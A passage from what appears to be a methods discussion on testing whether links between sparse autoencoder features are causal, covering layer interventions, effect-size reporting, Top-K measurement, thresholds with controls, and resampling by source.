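The original vector still reaches the target feature directly, so any change in the target comes from the layer's response. A copied feature would fall sharply under ordinary ablation but little or not at all in this test. If the source and target are several layers apart, each layer in between needs the same intervention.

Researchers should express the size of the effect as a share of the target's normal value. Kendiukhov divides the average change by a standard deviation, which helps find reliable effects but can make a very small one look strong. A target that falls from 10 to 9.99 in every cell has barely changed, even if the fall is almost identical each time. For Top-K SAEs, researchers should measure the target before the selection step, so that competition between features cannot create or hide an effect.

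Suppose the researcher decides in advance that a fall of at least 10% counts as an effect, and 60 of 200 linked pairs meet this threshold, compared with 20 of their 200 controls. Choosing pairs by co-activation would have tripled the chance of finding an edge, from 10% to 30%, but 140 of the 200 links would still have failed the test. If many pairs share a source, they are not independent, and the researcher should estimate the uncertainty in these percentages by resampling sources instead of individual pairs.

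Researchers should recheck pairs that fail the intervention test before discarding them, because a backup unit can compensate for the intervention and hide a real dependence. The same controls would work for links from regression-based graphs, so one experiment could show whether conditioning on other features improves on co-activation alone.
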